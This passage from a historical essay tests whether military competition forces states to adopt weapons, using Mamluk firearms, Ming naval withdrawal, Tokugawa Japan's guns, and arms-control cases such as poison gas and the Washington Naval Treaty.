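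Ibn Aja's account undermines much of the argument from silence, for this war and others. Civilian scholars wrote most of the surviving chronicles, and they could easily overlook a weapon or avoid the ugly new words for it. European travellers noticed more. One saw guards with small handguns escorting a pilgrim caravan near Damascus in the early 1430s, and in 1483 a mamluk with an arquebus escorted a German pilgrim in Egypt. A few gunmen prove little about an army, but the second case counts against the idea that no mamluk would use a firearm.

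### The war of 1485–91

The Mamluks and Ottomans then fought each other over Cilicia, a coastal plain in southern Anatolia. In 1485 a Mamluk army cast cannon at its camp there and used them to besiege Adana. The Ottomans sent a relief army, which disabled some of the guns but lost the battle, and in March 1486 the Mamluks captured the Ottoman sultan's son-in-law.

In 1488 an Ottoman fleet bombarded the coast road that the Mamluks had to use. The bombardment destroyed the Mamluk advance guard, and the rest of the army could not pass without heavy losses until a storm scattered the ships. The Mamluks then won the main battle, at Aga Çayırı. Irwin describes it as a cavalry battle in which firearms apparently mattered little.

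So an army of horsemen beat the Ottomans in the field only a generation before 1516. The peace of 1491 was less favourable to the Mamluks than these victories would suggest. The Ottomans left Cilicia, but the Mamluks had to give up the income from their property there to religious foundations for Mecca and Medina. According to Albrecht Fuess in *The Memory of Arabs*, the war exhausted the Mamluks but was a minor conflict for the Ottomans.

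The Ottomans responded to their defeats by strengthening the infantry at the centre of their battle line and making more artillery. The Mamluks had won, but they changed too. In 1490 Sultan Qaytbay offered extra pay to soldiers who learned to use the handgun, watched them demonstrate it, and sent them north with an army that sacked the suburbs of Kayseri. Fuess thinks he modelled these soldiers on the janissaries. If so, the Mamluks copied a rival they had just beaten. The mildest version of the compulsion claim predicts this, but Ayalon's account does not.

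### The black gunners and the killings of 1498

Qaytbay's young son, al-Nasir Muhammad, succeeded him in 1496 and faced revolts by his father's most powerful commanders. In 1497 two of them besieged him in the Cairo citadel, one after the other, and a unit of black slaves with handguns helped him defeat both. The second rebel had hired an Italian cannon founder named Domenico, whom the victors beheaded.

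The sultan began to parade through Cairo behind the gunners. In February 1498 he gave their commander, Faraj Allah, clothes and headgear reserved for the mamluk elite, along with permission to marry a white Circassian slave. The mamluks took up arms and killed Faraj Allah and about fifty of his 500 men, losing two of their own. The sultan's advisers persuaded him to stop giving guns to black slaves, and he promised to sell the slaves he had. Rivals killed the sultan that October.

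The ban did not last. In August 1498 the governor of Damascus raised his own unit of black gunners to keep order in the city, and in the spring of 1503 a new sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, sent 500 black slaves with guns to Arabia.

### A search for copper, saltpetre and allies

Al-Ghawri, who ruled from 1501 to 1516, was enthusiastic about guns. He had a new enemy to use them against, the Portuguese, whose ships were threatening Mamluk trade in the Indian Ocean and the Red Sea after Vasco da Gama sailed round Africa in 1498. He raised another body of gunners from Turkomans, Persians, sailors and the sons of mamluks. People called it the Fifth Corps, apparently because its men collected their pay a day after the four paydays of the other troops.

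The sultan's harder problem was finding materials. Egypt and Syria had little copper for casting cannon, and the best sources of timber, iron and saltpetre (the main ingredient of gunpowder) lay in Ottoman Anatolia. In 1509 an official at Aqaba sent him stones that were supposed to contain copper, but his founders melted them and found almost none. In 1511 a man discovered good saltpetre near Karak, and the delighted sultan thanked him and gave him ten dinars.

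A Mamluk envoy spent ten months in Venice in 1506–07 asking for help, and the Mamluks later complained that the artillery Venice had promised never came. The Ottomans gave more help, supplying wood, copper and marines from 1507. A joint fleet beat the Portuguese off the coast of India in January 1508 but later lost to them at Diu. The Mamluks had therefore come to depend on the Ottomans, who would soon conquer them, for war materials.

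### Mounted archers against early handguns

Ayalon assumed that the gun was the better weapon, but *Mounted Archery and Firearms* points out that he never compared it with the bow. The Mamluk bow was short, powerful and made of layered horn and sinew. According to Irwin, its arrows could hit a target 500 yards away and pierce plate armour at 50. Early handguns had a shorter range and fired much more slowly.

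The best modern evidence on old guns comes from an armoury in Graz, Austria, which test-fired sixteen of them in 1988–89. *The Replacement of the Composite Reflex Bow by Firearms in the Muscovite Cavalry* (Ostrowski 2010) reports that six of the ten long-barrelled guns scattered their bullets so widely that they hit the target only by chance. The oldest gun dated from 1571, so Ottoman guns of 1516 are unlikely to have been more accurate. However, some figures for bows overstate their practical range, because the longest recorded shots came from experts using special light arrows and trying only for distance.

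By a rough calculation, handguns could have added little to the Mamluks' volume of fire. Al-Ghawri took 5,000 royal mamluks to Syria in 1516. At six arrows a minute each, they could shoot 30,000 a minute until they ran out. A Venetian report put about 8,000 Ottoman janissaries in the Egyptian campaign that followed, half of them marksmen. If all 4,000 marksmen had handguns and fired once a minute, they would have fired 4,000 shots a minute. Bullets did more damage to armour, but it would have been foolish to take the archers off their horses and give them guns.

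The gun's real advantage was that an ordinary man could learn to use it quickly. Ostrowski suggests that Russian cavalry gave up the bow in the seventeenth century, while it was still the better weapon, partly because the state could no longer find enough skilled archers, though he admits that the Russian evidence is thin. The Mamluks had a similar shortage. One estimate puts their elite cavalry at 12,000 in the fourteenth century and 4,000 to 6,000 in the fifteenth, and plague struck again in 1505 and 1513. The janissaries, meanwhile, doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 in about fifty years.

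A sultan in this position had good reason to keep his archers mounted and add cheap gunners on foot, as Qaytbay and al-Ghawri did. This may have been a sensible division of labour rather than the contempt Ayalon saw in it. The Ottomans divided the work similarly. According to a Habsburg ambassador, the vizier Rustam Pasha gave muskets to a body of cavalry in 1552, but the men broke or lost them, complained that the powder dirtied their clothes, and got their bows back. If horsemen on the winning side also disliked guns, such dislike cannot by itself explain why the Mamluks lost.

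### Marj Dabiq and Raydaniyya

The armies met at Marj Dabiq, north of Aleppo, on 24 August 1516. Contemporaries gave widely different numbers, and modern historians have not settled them.

| | Mamluks | Ottomans |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in Syria, 1516 | 5,000–7,000 to 30,000 | 130,000 to 200,000 |
| Guns in Syria, 1516 | 25–30 cannon, no gun carts | 300 gun carts in one account; 30 guns at Damascus afterwards in another |
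| Troops in Egypt, 1517 | No reliable figure | 33,000–38,000 to 60,000 |
| Guns in Egypt, 1517 | Over 100 cannon on carts | No reliable figure |

The larger Ottoman totals are hard to believe, but the Ottomans almost certainly had more men. They placed their gunners behind chained carts, a formation they had learned from the Hungarians. The Mamluk cavalry attacked the wings successfully, and at noon the Mamluks seemed to be winning. HistoryNet recounts that they captured seven Ottoman standards and cut down some of the handgunners.

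Mamluk horsemen then stopped to loot the Ottoman supplies, and veterans resented having to charge while the sultan held back his newer recruits. Khayrbak, the governor of Aleppo, led his part of the army off the field. Al-Ghawri, who was about eighty, collapsed and died. The cavalry also could not break through the carts.

Even Ayalon's critics disagree about how much the guns contributed to the defeat. Fuess thinks Ottoman firepower overwhelmed the Mamluks, while Irwin thinks the artillery caused more panic than damage. Ayalon called firearms "by far the most important cause" of the defeat, relying on Ibn Zunbul, who wrote about half a century later. Irwin considers Ibn Zunbul closer to a historical novelist than a historian. The speeches in which Ibn Zunbul's mamluks denounce guns as unchivalrous are invented.

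One description of the battle says that each cannon killed at least fifty people. At that rate, thirty cannon would have killed at least 1,500, but Venetian, Rhodian and Ottoman informants put total Mamluk losses at only 500 to 1,000. The same informants reported about 15,000 Ottoman dead. Both figures are uncertain, but together they make a massacre by artillery unlikely.

The last sultan, Tumanbay, had five months to prepare for the next battle, at Raydaniyya outside Cairo in January 1517. He collected guns from all over Egypt, mounted more than a hundred cannon on carts, hired 200 Turkoman and North African artillerymen, and dug ditches to protect them. The Ottomans went round the position and attacked it from behind. Irwin concludes that Tumanbay relied too much on his guns. The sultan had copied the carts but not the cavalry attacks on the wings that made them effective, and his army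 waited for an attack from the front.

### Shortage, politics and misjudgement

Irwin and Fuess both conclude that the Mamluks wanted guns and could not get enough of them. Their hunt for copper and saltpetre is strong evidence that they wanted guns, and it fits Horowitz's emphasis on a state's capacity to adopt. But scarcity does not explain how the Mamluks used the guns they had. In February 1516 al-Ghawri sent 200 cannon to Alexandria in case the Ottomans attacked by sea, which they never did, and then took 25 to 30 to Syria. Many of his handgunners, perhaps all of them, were away in Arabia and Yemen because of the Portuguese. Both dangers were real, but preparing for them left him weakest against an Ottoman attack by land.

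A shortage of timber cannot fully explain why the Mamluks lacked gun carts in 1516, because Tumanbay assembled a hundred within months. Wheeled transport was rare in Egypt and Syria, where people used camels and mules, and the Damascus chronicler Ibn Tulun wrote that he had never seen anything like the Ottoman carts. Yet those carts had stopped the Safavid cavalry at Chaldiran in 1514, and the Mamluks expected the Ottomans to attack them next. Their victories in the 1480s may have persuaded them that a cavalry charge would still work.

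Part of Ayalon's case still holds. An elite can hold back an innovation without despising the weapon, by using violence to stop the people who use it from gaining the elite's rank. The killings of 1498 are an example. The mamluks had put up with the black gunners while they were merely useful, and attacked when the gunners' commander received the dress and the bride of a mamluk. Race and competition for pay were surely involved too. As a result, the gunners remained poor, low in status and easy to disband, while the janissaries were a permanent corps who stood beside their sultan in battle.

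Zouache (2015), in *Western vs. Eastern Way of War in the Late Medieval Near East*, accepts Irwin's revision and adds that archaeologists have found powder horns and bullets in the citadel of Damascus. The bullets are weak evidence because they could date from just after the Ottoman conquest. The written evidence is enough to reject the idea that the Mamluks refused firearms, but their politics may still have limited how well they used them.

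### What the conquest says about compulsion

If Ayalon is right, the Mamluks support the strongest version of the compulsion claim, since their state refused a useful weapon and disappeared. If Irwin and Fuess are right, the Mamluks never refused firearms, so their case cannot test that version. It does support the milder claim that rivalry encourages adoption. The Mamluks formed handgun units during a war with the Ottomans, sent the Fifth Corps to fight the Portuguese, and deployed gun carts after their defeat at Marj Dabiq.

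But the same reading is also a problem for the view that adoption saves states. The Mamluks did best against the Ottomans in the 1480s, when they had few handguns, and lost most decisively at Raydaniyya, where they had over a hundred cannon. A defender of the compulsion view can answer that the Mamluks adopted too little and too late, which is fair for gun carts. That answer would be more convincing with an independent measure of how many guns would have been enough. By the Venetian figures, even the Ottoman army in Egypt had only about one marksman for every eight other soldiers.

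Geography also made the defeat more damaging, because the Mamluks had no refuge like the Iranian plateau, where the Safavids retreated and rebuilt after Chaldiran.

The conquest destroyed the sultanate but not the mamluks. Selim made Khayrbak, who had helped to lose the war, governor of Egypt. Mamluk households kept importing and training slave soldiers under Ottoman rule, and they regained much of their power. Irwin (2000) quotes Edward Gibbon, who complained in 1788 that strangers and slaves had ruled Egypt for "above five hundred years". Theories of competition usually assume that rulers fear the destruction of their state, but some of these commanders could reasonably expect to survive it. When Napoleon invaded Egypt in 1798, mamluk horsemen charged his infantry with carbines and pistols, which gunmakers had by then made small enough to fire from the saddle.

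## Whether Ming China and Tokugawa Japan gave up useful arms

The Mamluks wanted firearms but struggled to get the materials for them, whereas Ming China and Tokugawa Japan are the best-known examples of strong states that turned away from a military capability they already had. China stopped sending its great fleets into the Indian Ocean after 1433, and Japan, according to a popular book of 1979, gave up guns for more than two centuries. Either case would be strong evidence against the claim that rivalry leaves states no choice, but only if the state gave up something useful while a rival could punish it for doing so.

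### Zheng He's fleets

Zheng He, a eunuch who served the Ming emperor Yongle, led seven expeditions between 1405 and 1433 to South-East Asia, India, the Persian Gulf and East Africa. The first had 317 ships, according to Macmillan's *Zheng He’s Voyages*, and each expedition took between 20,000 and 32,000 men. Vasco da Gama left Portugal for India in 1497 with four ships and about 170 men. EBSCO's *Zheng He's Naval Expeditions* puts the largest Chinese ships at up to 400 feet long, although many historians doubt that a wooden ship that long could have survived the open sea.

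The fleets sailed along established routes to display Chinese power and draw foreign rulers into relations with the emperor. At each stop Zheng He gave presents and invited the ruler to send envoys to China. He also used force, fighting Chinese pirates near the Straits of Malacca and deposing rulers in Java, Sumatra and Sri Lanka. In war, the fleets were useful mainly for landing troops and frightening small states.

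Officials complained that the voyages cost too much and brought back too little. Yongle was also building a new capital at Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal to supply it, occupying Annam (now northern Vietnam) and campaigning against the Mongols. The voyages took a fairly small share of this spending and may have earned more than they cost. But Yongle let his eunuchs draw money for the fleets directly from treasuries that the palace shared with the government, and he left them in control of the goods the fleets brought home. Civil officials therefore had to find the money but received none of the income, even when a voyage made a profit.

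After that, whether the fleets sailed depended on whether the emperor or his officials had the upper hand. After lightning burned down three new palace halls in 1421, Yongle asked for criticism in case Heaven was displeased, and officials attacked the voyages. He suspended them, imprisoned some of his critics, and ordered Zheng He to sea again in 1424, but died that summer. His son, who owed the throne to the officials, cancelled the voyages at once. Yongle's grandson sent out the last voyage in 1431, soon after the death of the finance minister who had opposed them.

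In 1435 an eight-year-old became emperor and the officials took control. They abolished the post responsible for seagoing ships, broke up the ships or converted them into boats unfit for the deep sea, and moved the marines to hauling grain on inland waterways. They also stopped most official purchases of silk and porcelain, so that the court would have little to export. In his guide to books on the subject, *A Global Mission Refused?*, Everdell notes that Louise Levathes's popular history presents the conflict partly as one between a faction that favoured expansion and Confucians who distrusted trade and foreigners. The fight over the treasuries explains the timing better, because the Confucians' distrust was old and the voyages stopped and restarted with each change of ruler.

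Elleman, in his *Editor's Preface* to a study of Ming sea power, raises three other possible causes: the loss of Annam in 1427, a Mongol attack in 1449 and the gradual collapse of Ming finances. The loss of Annam cannot have been decisive, since the last voyage left four years later. In 1449 the Oirats, a western Mongol people, destroyed a Ming army at Tumu, north-west of Beijing, and captured the young emperor, who had begun to favour overseas trade again. This defeat came sixteen years after the last voyage, so it cannot explain why the voyages ended. It does help to explain why nobody revived them, because the enemy who could reach the capital came by land.

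### What the Ming kept

Ming China gave up a state fleet of very large ocean-going ships and the organisation that ran it. It did not turn its back on the sea and on military technology, as the popular version of this story claims. The ships did not all disappear at once, and Macmillan dates the breaking up of the last ones with three or more masts to after 1474. Chinese merchants continued to trade overseas, and *Oceans of History, Seas of Change* describes trade networks that the mid-Ming government approved.

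The Ming also kept their guns. When the Oirats reached Beijing a few weeks after Tumu, the defenders ambushed them with firearms outside the walls and killed a brother of their leader.

In 1435 the Ming court had no rival in sight that could punish it at sea for its decision. Zheng He had overthrown rulers across the region without meeting a comparable navy, and the first Portuguese ships did not reach the Chinese coast until the 1510s. When the Portuguese fought the Ming near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522, they lost both times to a coastal fleet of war junks, so it is hard to see what Zheng He's ships would have added.

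Piracy did Ming China more serious harm. The first Ming emperor had banned private overseas trade in 1371, long before Zheng He's voyages ended, and later rulers kept the ban with varying strictness. The ban turned many coastal merchants into smugglers, and in the 1540s and 1550s some of them led large bands of raiders. People called the raiders Japanese pirates, although most were Chinese. The coastal garrisons had lost most of their men and ships, so in 1555 fewer than a hundred raiders were able to march inland for more than two months and reach the outskirts of Nanjing. The raids declined in the 1560s, after General Qi Jiguang had trained new troops and the court had legalised private trade from a port in Fujian.

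The Ming did suffer for neglecting the coast, but they needed patrol boats, trained soldiers and a sensible trade law rather than an ocean-going fleet, which would have been poorly suited to stopping smugglers in small boats.

The argument that the court chose badly is mainly about wealth. According to Everdell, the economic historian Kenneth Pomeranz treats the withdrawal from overseas trade as a pivotal step towards the later gap between China and the industrial West. Private merchants kept trading, however, so the loss was smaller than "withdrawal" implies. The military harm, if any, came even later. British warships defeated China in the war of 1839–42, four centuries after the last voyage and under a different dynasty. No official in 1435 could have taken that danger into account, and harm so far in the future has little influence on what a government does.

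### Copying the Portuguese and the Japanese

The Ming dynasty adopted foreign guns when it met armed rivals. Portuguese ships carried a light cannon that loaded from the rear. Its crew could fill several removable chambers with powder and shot in advance, then slot them in one after another, so it fired much faster than a gun loaded at the muzzle. Wang Hong, the official who fought the Portuguese in 1521, obtained the design from Chinese who had worked for them. He later urged the court to put the guns in its northern forts for use against the Mongols. Ming records list 4,000 small guns of this type made in 1528.

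The Ming copied a rival they had just beaten in these battles, so defeat did not force them to copy. The Mamluks did the same when they trained handgunners in 1490. Putting the guns in forts avoided the difficulties of using them on the steppe, which Kenneth Chase describes.

In 1592 a Japanese army landed in Korea, took Seoul in about three weeks and then captured Pyongyang. Its soldiers had far more matchlocks than the Koreans. A Ming army retook Pyongyang early in 1593, largely with heavy cannon, of which the Japanese had few. A few weeks later the Ming commander hurried towards Seoul with cavalry, leaving most of his guns behind, and the Japanese beat him. Ming officers noticed how well Japanese matchlocks performed and had captured gunners train Chinese troops.

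The Ming adopted another foreign weapon in the 1620s, a long, muzzle-loading European cannon. In 1626 several of these guns helped the fortress of Ningyuan hold off the Manchus, who would later found the Qing dynasty. By 1631 the Manchus were casting their own, and two years later mutinous Ming officers brought them trained gun crews. In 1644 Chinese rebels took Beijing from the bankrupt Ming government, and the Manchus then drove the rebels out. Prompt adoption did not save the Ming, because their rivals could adopt the cannon too and the government could not pay its soldiers.

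This record fits Tonio Andrade's finding that Chinese innovation followed the frequency of war. The Ming are also a poor example of a state refusing useful arms, because they abandoned one expensive capability that no enemy required them to keep, and for two centuries they adopted almost every useful gun they encountered.

### Perrin's account of Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the bolder claim in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan adopted firearms on a large scale and then, from 1603, began to give them up. According to the summary of his book in *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), one Japanese army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle within about thirty years of the arrival of the first Portuguese guns in 1543, and the force that invaded Korea had 40,000. Perrin thought Japan probably had more and better firearms than any European country before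 it began to give them up.

According to Perrin, the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had spent their lives mastering the sword and hated a weapon that let a briefly trained peasant kill them. The government monopolized gun production and allowed very little of it. Guns gradually went out of use until 1853, when American warships arrived and the Japanese saw they could not defend themselves.

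Perrin believed Japan's turn away from guns proved that people can control technology, and many readers applied the lesson to nuclear weapons. RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb* reviewed Perrin's book together with one on the dangers of nuclear war. Watt was doubtful, because this happened during a long peace in a closed country.

Perrin stresses that a government succeeded in suppressing a weapon, but Allan Dafoe draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same story. He argues that Japan could do without guns only because it had no serious enemy, and he takes its rapid rearmament after foreign warships arrived in 1853 as evidence that the pressure had returned. Both readings assume that Japan actually gave up guns.

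### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians have rejected that assumption since the 1980s, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) sets out their evidence in English. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then unifying the country, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. In practice his officials mostly wanted the swords, because carrying a pair marked a man as a samurai. Local surveys show that villagers under the Tokugawa kept guns to protect their crops and to hunt.

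| Place | Year | Guns in villagers' hands | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Kumamoto | 1634 | 1,630 | 2,173 in 1641 |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | More than 1,000 | 200 held by the samurai |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Mibu | 1863 | 158 | 80 that the lord had to keep for war in 1633 |

The government's behaviour after a revolt is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. In 1637–38 an estimated 37,000 people in Kyushu, including fighters' families, rose against their lords. Many of the rebels were good shots, and it took about 120,000 government troops to defeat them. The lord of one of the rebel areas then confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but in 1639 his successor, appointed by the central government, gave them back.

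The authorities did control these guns. A villager needed a licence, and the lord nominally owned the weapon. Enomoto describes one village that took a gun from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone it trusted more. Villagers and lords largely refrained from shooting at each other, and protesters who brought guns usually fired them only as signals. David Howell, an American historian of Japan and another of Perrin's critics, argues that for most of the period people regarded village guns as farm tools. From the 1840s, as gangs of outlaws made the countryside more dangerous, villagers began to see them as weapons again.

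Evidence of guns in villages rebuts only part of Perrin's argument, though, because a farmer scaring boars with an old matchlock adds little to an army. Military adoption depends on what the samurai did.

### Guns in samurai hands

*Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) finds that the samurai kept their guns and gave them a higher status. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject, and their teachers presented shooting as a martial art that took years to master. From 1620 the shogun, Japan's military ruler, included a ceremonial salvo in the New Year celebrations. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) likewise describes guns moving from the battlefield into ceremonies that supported the rulers' authority. This evidence gives little support to Perrin's claim that the samurai despised the gun as a peasant's weapon.

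The samurai of Tokugawa Japan kept their guns but stopped improving them and let them become obsolete. Japanese officials knew of flintlocks by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained curiosities. Large armies no longer practised fighting with firearms, although lords took gunners in their processions to the capital.

Historians disagree about why guns declined in Tokugawa Japan. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes the historian Conrad Totman, who wrote in a review of Perrin that "Guns went out of style because war ended". Peter Lorge, who has written on gunpowder in Asia, agrees that peace made guns irrelevant. Alexander Astroth replies that the Tokugawa stopped production to keep weapons from the regional lords. In 1607 they required gunsmiths to work in Nagahama and to get government approval for every order. The government later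 paid the gunsmiths a salary even when they made nothing.

Figures for gunmaking support parts of both arguments but cast doubt on Perrin's dates. Sakai, another centre of the trade, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s, decades after Japan had supposedly begun to give up the gun. Much of the demand came from villages. By the end of the century, Sakai's output had fallen to about 500 a year on one count and below 50 on another. Japan was at peace throughout, so peace alone cannot explain the rise and fall. The sharpest drops followed new restrictions on ownership, as Astroth would expect. However, the Sakai figures exaggerate the national decline, because village gunsmiths took over some of its business.

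The figures for Nagahama are of limited use because two sources disagree about the period they cover. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* describes a standing government order, in force in 1673, for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. Galindo García gives the same two numbers as totals for the whole period from 1625 to 1673. The first reading implies an average of about 194 guns a year, and the second about eight.

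Peace and policy also overlap as explanations, because policy helped to make the peace. Toru Hoya, of the University of Tokyo, discusses the military revolution thesis in relation to sixteenth-century Japan. If it applies there, firearms helped a few warlords to unify Japan, and unification ended the wars that had spread firearms. The Tokugawa then kept potential rivals weak by making lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital as hostages, spend heavily on travelling there, and ask permission to repair a castle.

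### Rearmament before and after 1853

Some Japanese began to modernise before the Americans came, so Perrin's account of the end of the story is also too simple. They were reacting to Britain's defeat of China in the war of 1839–42, which alarmed officials who had thought of China as the greatest power in the region. In 1841 Takashima Shuhan, an official from Nagasaki who had bought Dutch weapons, demonstrated Western drill and artillery near the capital. In 1850 the lord of Saga, whose men guarded Nagasaki harbour, began building a furnace to cast iron cannon.

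It was also slow, partly for domestic reasons. Takashima was arrested in 1842 at the instigation of a conservative rival and was held until 1853. The government was short of money and wary of letting the lords rearm. When Commodore Matthew Perry anchored near the capital in July 1853 with four American warships, two of them steamers, Japan had few guns that could threaten the ships. The next year it signed a treaty opening two ports.

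Change came much faster after Perry's visit. Within months the government lifted its ban on building large ships, began new harbour batteries and released Takashima. By 1855 Dutch officers were training a Japanese navy at Nagasaki. Satsuma and Choshu, two domains that had been hostile to foreigners, began buying foreign weapons after fighting Western ships. A British squadron bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of Satsuma, in 1863, and ships from four Western countries destroyed Choshu's batteries in 1864. Choshu acquired about 7,000 modern rifles in 1865, armed commoners as well as samurai, and the following year defeated a much larger force sent by the shogun.

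The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1877 its conscripts put down a revolt by samurai from Satsuma, who had started with rifles and relied increasingly on swords as their ammunition ran out. The government also took thousands of old matchlocks out of storage and refitted them with modern firing mechanisms, which it could do only because Tokugawa Japan had not given up the gun.

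The Meiji reforms support the strong version of the compulsion claim better than anything in the preceding two centuries. Foreign threats exposed Japan's weakness, the Tokugawa lost power after falling behind, and their successors transformed the army and society within a decade. However, no foreign power conquered Japan. The domains of Satsuma and Choshu overthrew the shogun, using foreign rifles. Some of the pressure to adopt new arms came from inside the country, where the rivalry that the Tokugawa had suppressed broke out again.

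### Was there really no rival?

Supporters of the compulsion view can argue that Ming China had no dangerous rival at sea and Tokugawa Japan had none on land, so the theory never predicted that they would keep up. *No True Scotland*, an essay on technology in premodern societies, warns against discounting awkward historical cases too readily, so this answer needs evidence beyond the absence of attacks.

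The evidence available by 1435 is enough to judge whether the Ming gave up useful arms. By then their fleets had visited nearly every port from which a naval attack could have come, and had beaten whoever resisted. Yongle had moved the capital north and campaigned five times against the Mongols, which shows that the court thought the danger lay in the north well before Tumu.

Japan is a harder case because it may have had a neighbor that was able to attack but unwilling to. Portugal was not able to, and it did nothing in return when the Japanese executed 61 members of a Portuguese embassy in 1640. But the Qing might have been. In 1683 they sent a fleet with about 20,000 men against Taiwan, across a strait nearly as wide as the one between Korea and Japan. They apparently did not want to attack Japan, but a cautious shogun could not have been sure of that at the time. The best evidence of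 whether Japan felt threatened is what the Tokugawa believed then, and they did question the captains of Chinese ships at Nagasaki for news of the mainland.

The claim that Japan had no rival is much weaker after 1800. Russians raided Japanese outposts in the north in 1806 and 1807. In 1808 a British frigate entered Nagasaki harbour, and its captain threatened to burn the ships there unless he received supplies. The garrison was far below its required strength, and the magistrate in charge killed himself. Yet serious rearmament did not begin for another forty years. Those who hold that military competition compels states to adopt new weapons can fairly answer that a captain demanding food was not an invasion, and that steamships later made the threat much greater. Even so, the Japanese government tolerated a visible military weakness for more than a generation while European weapons were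 changing quickly.

Until about 1800, both countries behaved as the theory predicts, but neither was a hard test of it. China stopped paying for ships it did not need, and Japan let its guns grow old while it was at peace. Critics have also weakened part of Dafoe's evidence from Japan by showing that peace did not revive any hostility to guns among the samurai who taught marksmanship as a martial art.

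Tokugawa Japan still supports part of Perrin's hope, because people there ended the competition itself. More than two hundred lords with their own soldiers went over two centuries without an arms race, although many had fought each other within living memory when the peace began. They did so under a shogun who held their families hostage and could confiscate their lands, and no one has that power over sovereign states.

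## Whether rivals can agree not to adopt a weapon

An agreement between states to forgo a weapon lasts only while each side would rather keep the agreement than break it. Ruben Brekelmans, speaking as Dutch defence minister, said that governments deciding how far to restrict military AI face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The article also reports that the United States and China both declined to sign a 2026 declaration on the subject.

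### The adoption game

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. If both abstain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both adopt, each gets 2, because they have spent money and neither has gained on the other. A state that adopts alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each state does better by adopting, whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Both therefore adopt, although both would be better off if neither did.

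Now cut the lone adopter's gain to 2.5. A state that expects its rival to abstain does better by abstaining too, but a state that expects its rival to adopt should still adopt. If p is the chance that the rival abstains, abstaining is better when:

3p > 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so p > 0.8

Each state therefore has to be more than 80 per cent sure of the other. The table shows how different changes to the first game affect the confidence needed.

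| Version of the game | Lone adopter gets | Lone abstainer gets | Each gets if both adopt | Confidence needed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 2 | No level is enough |
| Weapon has less military value | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Rival detects the weapon and matches it | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 50% |
| Accidents cost every adopter 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the third version, the rival catches up after a quarter of the period. The cheat gets 4 for that quarter and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5, while the victim averages 1.5. Quick detection and retaliation therefore reduce both the gain from cheating and the loss from misplaced trust.

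The strongest version of the claim that military competition compels states to adopt weapons implies that agreements fail whenever a weapon is worth having. The game suggests that this is too simple, because a weapon can be worth having if rivals lack it and still not be worth a race. But the numbers in the game are invented, and real governments have to guess at theirs.

### Poison gas

Before the First World War the main European powers had promised not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915 Germany got round the wording by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and Britain replied with gas of its own five months later. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war but did little to decide the outcome, partly because armies soon issued masks.

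The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but allowed states to keep it, and many reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks, but none used gas against the others in battle. Churchill had warned Germany in 1942 that Britain would retaliate, and German leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents like their own. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany. They advised that it would not be decisive and that Germany would respond in kind.

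States still used gas against people who could not retaliate. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, yet its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935–36. Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Nazi Germany held back from using gas on the battlefield but murdered people with it in its extermination camps.

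Gas was useful against people who had no masks or gas of their own, and restraint mostly failed in those cases. Restraint held between well-equipped armies, which had little to gain from using gas on each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections. Its members have destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, but those with large armies were giving up weapons they no longer valued much. Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons against rebels who had none.

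### Battleships

Naval limits are a better test, because in 1922 most admirals still thought battleships decided wars at sea. The United States, Britain and Japan had just begun an expensive building race. They agreed with France and Italy in Washington that February to limit the total weight of their battleships. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. The five countries also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and in 1930 the three largest navies extended the pause to the end of 1936.

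Britain, the United States and Japan kept to the pause in battleship building that they agreed to in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Apart from two ships that the treaty allowed Britain, none of them began a new battleship until 1937. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, so no government could expect to get far ahead in secret. Cheating on smaller ships was easier, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the weight limit by a tenth or more.

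The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, a weapon its signatories valued, for almost fifteen years, even though those states distrusted each other. Because it only capped battleships, the navies kept existing ones, and they also built many cruisers and converted some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan, by then expanding in China, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the weight the treaty had allowed.

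Rules on submarines did much worse. The 1930 treaty required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, which meant surfacing and giving up concealment, its main advantage. Germany accepted the rule in 1936 and abandoned it soon after war broke out. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

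### Nuclear weapons and programmes

Most states that gave up nuclear weapons did so when the danger had faded or another state offered protection, and some governments had wanted the bomb partly as a symbol. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that states can resist pressure from rivals to adopt a powerful weapon.

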